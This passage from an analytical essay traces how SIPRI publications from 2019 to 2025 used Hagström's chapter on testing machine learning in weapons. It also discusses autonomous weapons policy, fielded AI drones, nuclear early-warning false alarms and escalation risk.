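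The review also does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for what it hits, and better testing of the detector would not settle either question.

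In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually after that. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in July. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI along with rigorous testing, and it gives the intelligence and defence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

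It also defines *robustness* as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". In Hagström's terms, this means performing well outside the design space, where he says behaviour is unpredictable. Testers may find that a weapon works in some conditions its designers did not intend, such as fog or a damaged lens, but they can't extend that result to conditions nobody has thought of.

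Congress may make some of these requirements law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June that would write the review into law, specify testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could be especially useful because it would record how weapons behave in real use. The bill would also put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking these weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

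Meanwhile, the pressure to field weapons quickly is growing. The Pentagon sees modernised testing as a crucial part of getting new capabilities to its forces faster (Oakley 2026, *Weapon Systems Testing*). It also plans a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

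The EU's AI Act sets testing requirements for high-risk civilian systems but excludes systems that serve only military purposes. Much of the debate about weapons is instead about "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Eklund concludes that this concept is not defined well enough to form the basis of any regulation. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition either. Testers can measure how often a detector is wrong, but they can't check whether a weapon meets a standard of human control until that standard is defined.

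### Learned models in fielded weapons

Armed forces already use weapons with AI, although the verification problem remains unsolved. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly use AI to find, select and engage targets without an operator, even when jamming cuts its radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while software on the drones could adjust the flight path after a lost signal, identify targets by computer vision and trigger detonation on impact.

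Evidence that weapons are fully autonomous is often weaker than evidence that they use machine learning. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes that description. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has authorised fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

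Hagström's statement that machine learning was not yet common in weapons is therefore out of date, but the way armed forces use it partly supports his reasoning. When an operator picks the target and a learned model steers only the last stage of the attack, the model has to track one object briefly. Testers can check this task much more thoroughly than an open-ended search for anything that looks like a tank. The operator has also seen the area and can judge whether civilians are nearby, much as a Phalanx crew checks the surroundings before switching to automatic mode.

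Small drones are also cheap enough for an army to tolerate many failures, at least when a drone loses its target and crashes in a field. A low price does not make it acceptable for a drone to lose its target and lock on to an ambulance. Trials that record only hits and misses would count both failures as misses.

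## How SIPRI used the chapter in 2019 and afterwards

Hagström's chapter is about sensors, models and test procedures, but SIPRI published it in a book about nuclear risk, so Boulanin, the editor, had to connect the two subjects. He summarised the chapter in his introduction and again in his conclusion, and both times he stated Hagström's claims more definitely than Hagström had. Similar arguments appear in SIPRI's final report of 2020 and a 2025 paper, mostly attributed to other people.

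### The editor's two summaries

In the introduction, Boulanin attributes to Hagström the view that learned models are opaque and so "cannot be certified for use using existing methods of testing and verification". Hagström's own claim is milder. He writes that the way such models are created "complicates testing and verification procedures", and that making them transparent is still an open research problem. Under Hagström's version, which seems the better of the two, an army could field a learned weapon for a narrow task after enough realistic trials, whereas under Boulanin's a careful army would have to wait for new test methods.

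Boulanin also makes Hagström sound more optimistic than he is. In Boulanin's summary, machine learning could offer "major qualitative improvements" to many military applications, from cyber-defence to the handling of surveillance data. Hagström does not list cyber-defence among his four uses, but it is a fair extension of one of them, because software can detect intruders in a computer network as anomalies. The chapter gives less support for the claim of major improvements. Hagström says that the methods suit certain tasks and "can prove to be useful" in analysing surveillance data, but that their usefulness for weapons is not obvious.

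The largest change concerns predictability. Boulanin describes a "paradoxical requirement" that a system's behaviour be predictable to its operators but not to the enemy. Hagström never calls this a paradox, and his clearest sentence asks for predictable *effects* and unpredictable *behaviour*, which the weaving missile can combine. Boulanin uses "behaviour" for both, which turns two requirements that are difficult to combine into a near contradiction. Hagström contributes to the confusion, because elsewhere he also wants the commander to foresee how the weapon will behave.

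In the conclusion, Boulanin quotes the same sentence but ends the quotation before the mention of the opponent. He then takes up the gap between experimental tools and fielded systems, which Hagström only notes. Boulanin calls it an important gap "to be filled" and says that armed forces must first solve some complex testing problems. He treats the obstacles mainly as causes of delay, whereas Hagström left open whether the methods would ever suit weapons.

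Boulanin draws on these and other contributions for the volume's general warning, which is that policymakers should worry less about superintelligent machines than about armed forces that underestimate or disregard the limits of current AI. Hagström describes the limits but gives no reason to expect anyone to ignore them, and the weapon developers in his chapter are cautious. Boulanin takes the worry about recklessness from other contributors. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, thought the performance benefits might be "irresistible" to developers and their government sponsors. Frank Sauer and Justin Bronk, who study military technology, feared that some states would lower their safety standards to stay ahead.

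Boulanin then lists four limits on which the contributors broadly agree: AI is brittle, learned systems are opaque and unpredictable, they can contain human bias, and opponents can attack them. He leaves out the shortage of data, which was prominent in his first summary of Hagström. This is strange in a book on nuclear risk, because few military problems have less data than nuclear war.

### The final report of 2020

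SIPRI's two-year project ended with a longer study by its own researchers, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020). One chapter explains machine learning and its possible nuclear uses. They cite Hagström once in that chapter, in footnote 32, together with a primer by two American researchers. The footnote supports a list of tasks that machine learning does well, such as recognising images and classifying data, although Hagström's own chapter is sceptical about the technology.

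The footnote also wrongly places Hagström's chapter on pages 119–27 of the 2019 volume. Those pages belong to an essay by Anja Kaspersen and Chris King on governing nuclear risk. Hagström's chapter is on pages 32–38.

Just after the footnote, Boulanin and colleagues explain that learned systems work like a black box and may fail in ways their designers never imagined. They cite the roboticist Ludovic Righetti, from the Red Cross's report on its 2016 expert meeting. The same report includes Hagström's earlier account of unpredictability. Citing Righetti instead of Hagström probably means little, since many engineers were making the point by then and Boulanin and colleagues say they based this part of the study largely on Boulanin's 2019 primer, but it leaves no evidence that Hagström shaped their view.

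They do provide evidence that he lacked. In one experiment, changes too small for a person to notice caused a program to label a picture of a lion as a car or a building. In another, researchers produced images that meant nothing to people but that a program identified as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Both results support Hagström's suspicion that a complex system may have weaknesses an opponent can exploit, and show that an opponent may not need a convincing decoy.

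The American systems in the study are also consistent with his description of cautious adoption. Boulanin and colleagues found that the AI in use in the US armed forces still relied on traditional, hand-coded programming. Its target recognition could identify only large military objects of types defined in advance. Only two of the newer aircraft and vessels they discuss, a tanker drone for the navy and a very large unmanned submarine, had become official acquisition programmes. The others included a swarm of more than 100 small drones. They cite the engineer Mary Cummings, not Hagström, on the difficulty of getting from development to use.

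The 2020 study also discusses data, but chiefly as something armed forces need to obtain. The authors report that major military powers have come to regard data as the new oil. Britain's defence ministry lists access to suitable data sets among its main difficulties, and the Pentagon lacks access to much of the data that technology companies hold. Money, law or an alliance can relieve such shortages, as Britain's later agreement with Ukraine shows, but they do not help with those problems Hagström describes for which hardly any data exist.

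The authors are also more hopeful than he is about artificial data. They suggest that engineers could train target recognition on realistic pictures from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They expect such systems to perform much better than traditional target recognition. The Dutch experiments of 2026 partly support their view, although the generator still needed real photographs of the vehicles.

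By 2020, the key question for Boulanin and colleagues had become "not if, but when, how and by whom" recent advances in AI would be adopted in states' nuclear forces. Their question covers a wide range of uses, including maintenance and the analysis of satellite images, so it does not directly contradict Hagström's doubts about weapons. But someone who starts from it will look for ways to manage adoption and is less likely to ask whether a particular use is a bad idea.

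### Launch orders and warnings of attack

Boulanin's chapter on nuclear weapon systems is where the volume comes closest to using Hagström's chapter on a nuclear question. Boulanin argues that learned algorithms are too unpredictable for nuclear command and control, the arrangements through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, he says, states should not rely on algorithms that engineers and operators cannot fully understand. In a note on predictability, he refers readers to Hagström's chapter and to his own primer.

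Boulanin adds that states could automate command and control further with hand-written rules. This limits how much Hagström's argument can prove. The Soviet Union deployed such a system, Perimetr, in 1985. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, the system checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and whether the link to the General Staff's war room had been lost. If all three conditions held, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. An engineer could understand all of these rules, but the system would be alarming even if it followed them perfectly, because a faulty sensor and a broken cable might satisfy two of the conditions in peacetime. Opacity is a good reason to keep machine learning away from launch decisions, but there would still be a case against automating them if researchers solved that problem.

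The 2020 study repeats Boulanin's passage with few changes, but cites a newer article on AI and deterrence instead of Hagström. It also includes a dissenting view from two American experts. In August 2019, three months after SIPRI published Hagström's chapter, they called on the United States to develop a fully automated command system based on machine learning.

Hagström's argument about data also applies to nuclear weapons, though more to warning of an attack than to launching one. Boulanin suggests that machine learning could help commanders predict an adversary's deployment and use of nuclear weapons, and recognise more quickly and reliably that an attack is under way. He does not discuss what data such a system would learn from. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power. Forty years of daily records would contain about 14,600 days without an attack, and a program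 that always reported "no attack" would be right every day. Planners could add examples from war games, but these would reflect how the planners imagine an attack, which is Hagström's objection to simulated data.

The objection does not apply to all early warning. States test missiles regularly, so recordings of launches exist, and known equations describe how a ballistic missile flies. A machine-learning system could reasonably help to spot a launch. But it cannot learn from past cases whether a launch, or an unusual movement of troops, means that a government has decided to start a nuclear war.

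Boulanin and colleagues recount three false alarms that show why this matters. In November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no attack, and later learned that a training simulation had got into the live display. In June 1980, a single faulty computer chip caused another false warning, which was again identified by checking the raw data. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team could not check the report against other sources. Petrov judged it false, partly because he knew the system's weaknesses and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

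Petrov's second reason came from thinking about what an attacker would want to achieve, not from a pattern in earlier sensor readings. An engineer could now write a rule that treats very small attacks as suspicious, but the rule would copy Petrov's reasoning, and an adversary who knew it could exploit it.

### From unreliable weapons to frightened governments

In June 2025 SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by its researchers Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They cite three chapters of the 2019 volume, but not Hagström's. They cite Hawley's study of the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that people trust automation too readily, much as Hagström did. They still list brittleness and lack of transparency among the technology's limits, citing newer sources.

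When discussing prediction, Chernavskikh and Palayer draw a distinction similar to Hagström's between equations and data. They expect AI to do well where physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and badly at inferring intentions from actions. They argue that intentions are partly hidden from observation, so even a long record of crises might not be enough, whereas Hagström's argument would attribute the difficulty to a lack of past cases.

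Chernavskikh and Palayer write mainly about AI outside nuclear forces, and they begin with decision support. Hagström gave this use one sentence and counted it among those that suit machine learning. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that it could push leaders towards nuclear war even if humans take every decision. Even without recommending anything, the software can make an opponent look more threatening through what it shows and how it words it. Officials may then accept this picture without much scrutiny, especially if the software has also sped up events and left them little time. The danger is greater for Russia and the United States, which keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, than for China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. They suggest several layers of human authorisation and checks against independent sources,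 like those that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

They also worry about conventional weapons and sensors that could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Hagström's requirements do little to reduce this risk. Suppose a state builds a drone that reliably finds mobile missile launchers, stays within its assigned area and passes every test. Its commander can predict its effects, as Hagström requires. But a government that depends on those launchers to deter an attack has more to fear from this drone than from one that often misses, and in a crisis it might feel pressure to fire its missiles before it loses them.

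The drone could lead a state to take dangerous steps even if it did not work. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had argued in the 2019 volume that a state might take such steps merely because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its nuclear forces. Such beliefs are hard to correct because much of the capability is in software, which outsiders cannot count or photograph as they can missiles. Hagström's doubts about weapons that use machine learning might reassure such a government, but the government has no way to run the trials that would confirm those doubts.

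Chernavskikh and Palayer do not think the large arsenals are in immediate danger. A successful strike would still have to destroy submarines, missile silos and dispersed airbases, and they expect the most advanced nuclear powers to keep enough weapons to retaliate. They are more concerned about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. They note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. However, Russia has one of the two largest arsenals and could absorb the loss of a few bombers more easily than Pakistan could the loss of its launchers.
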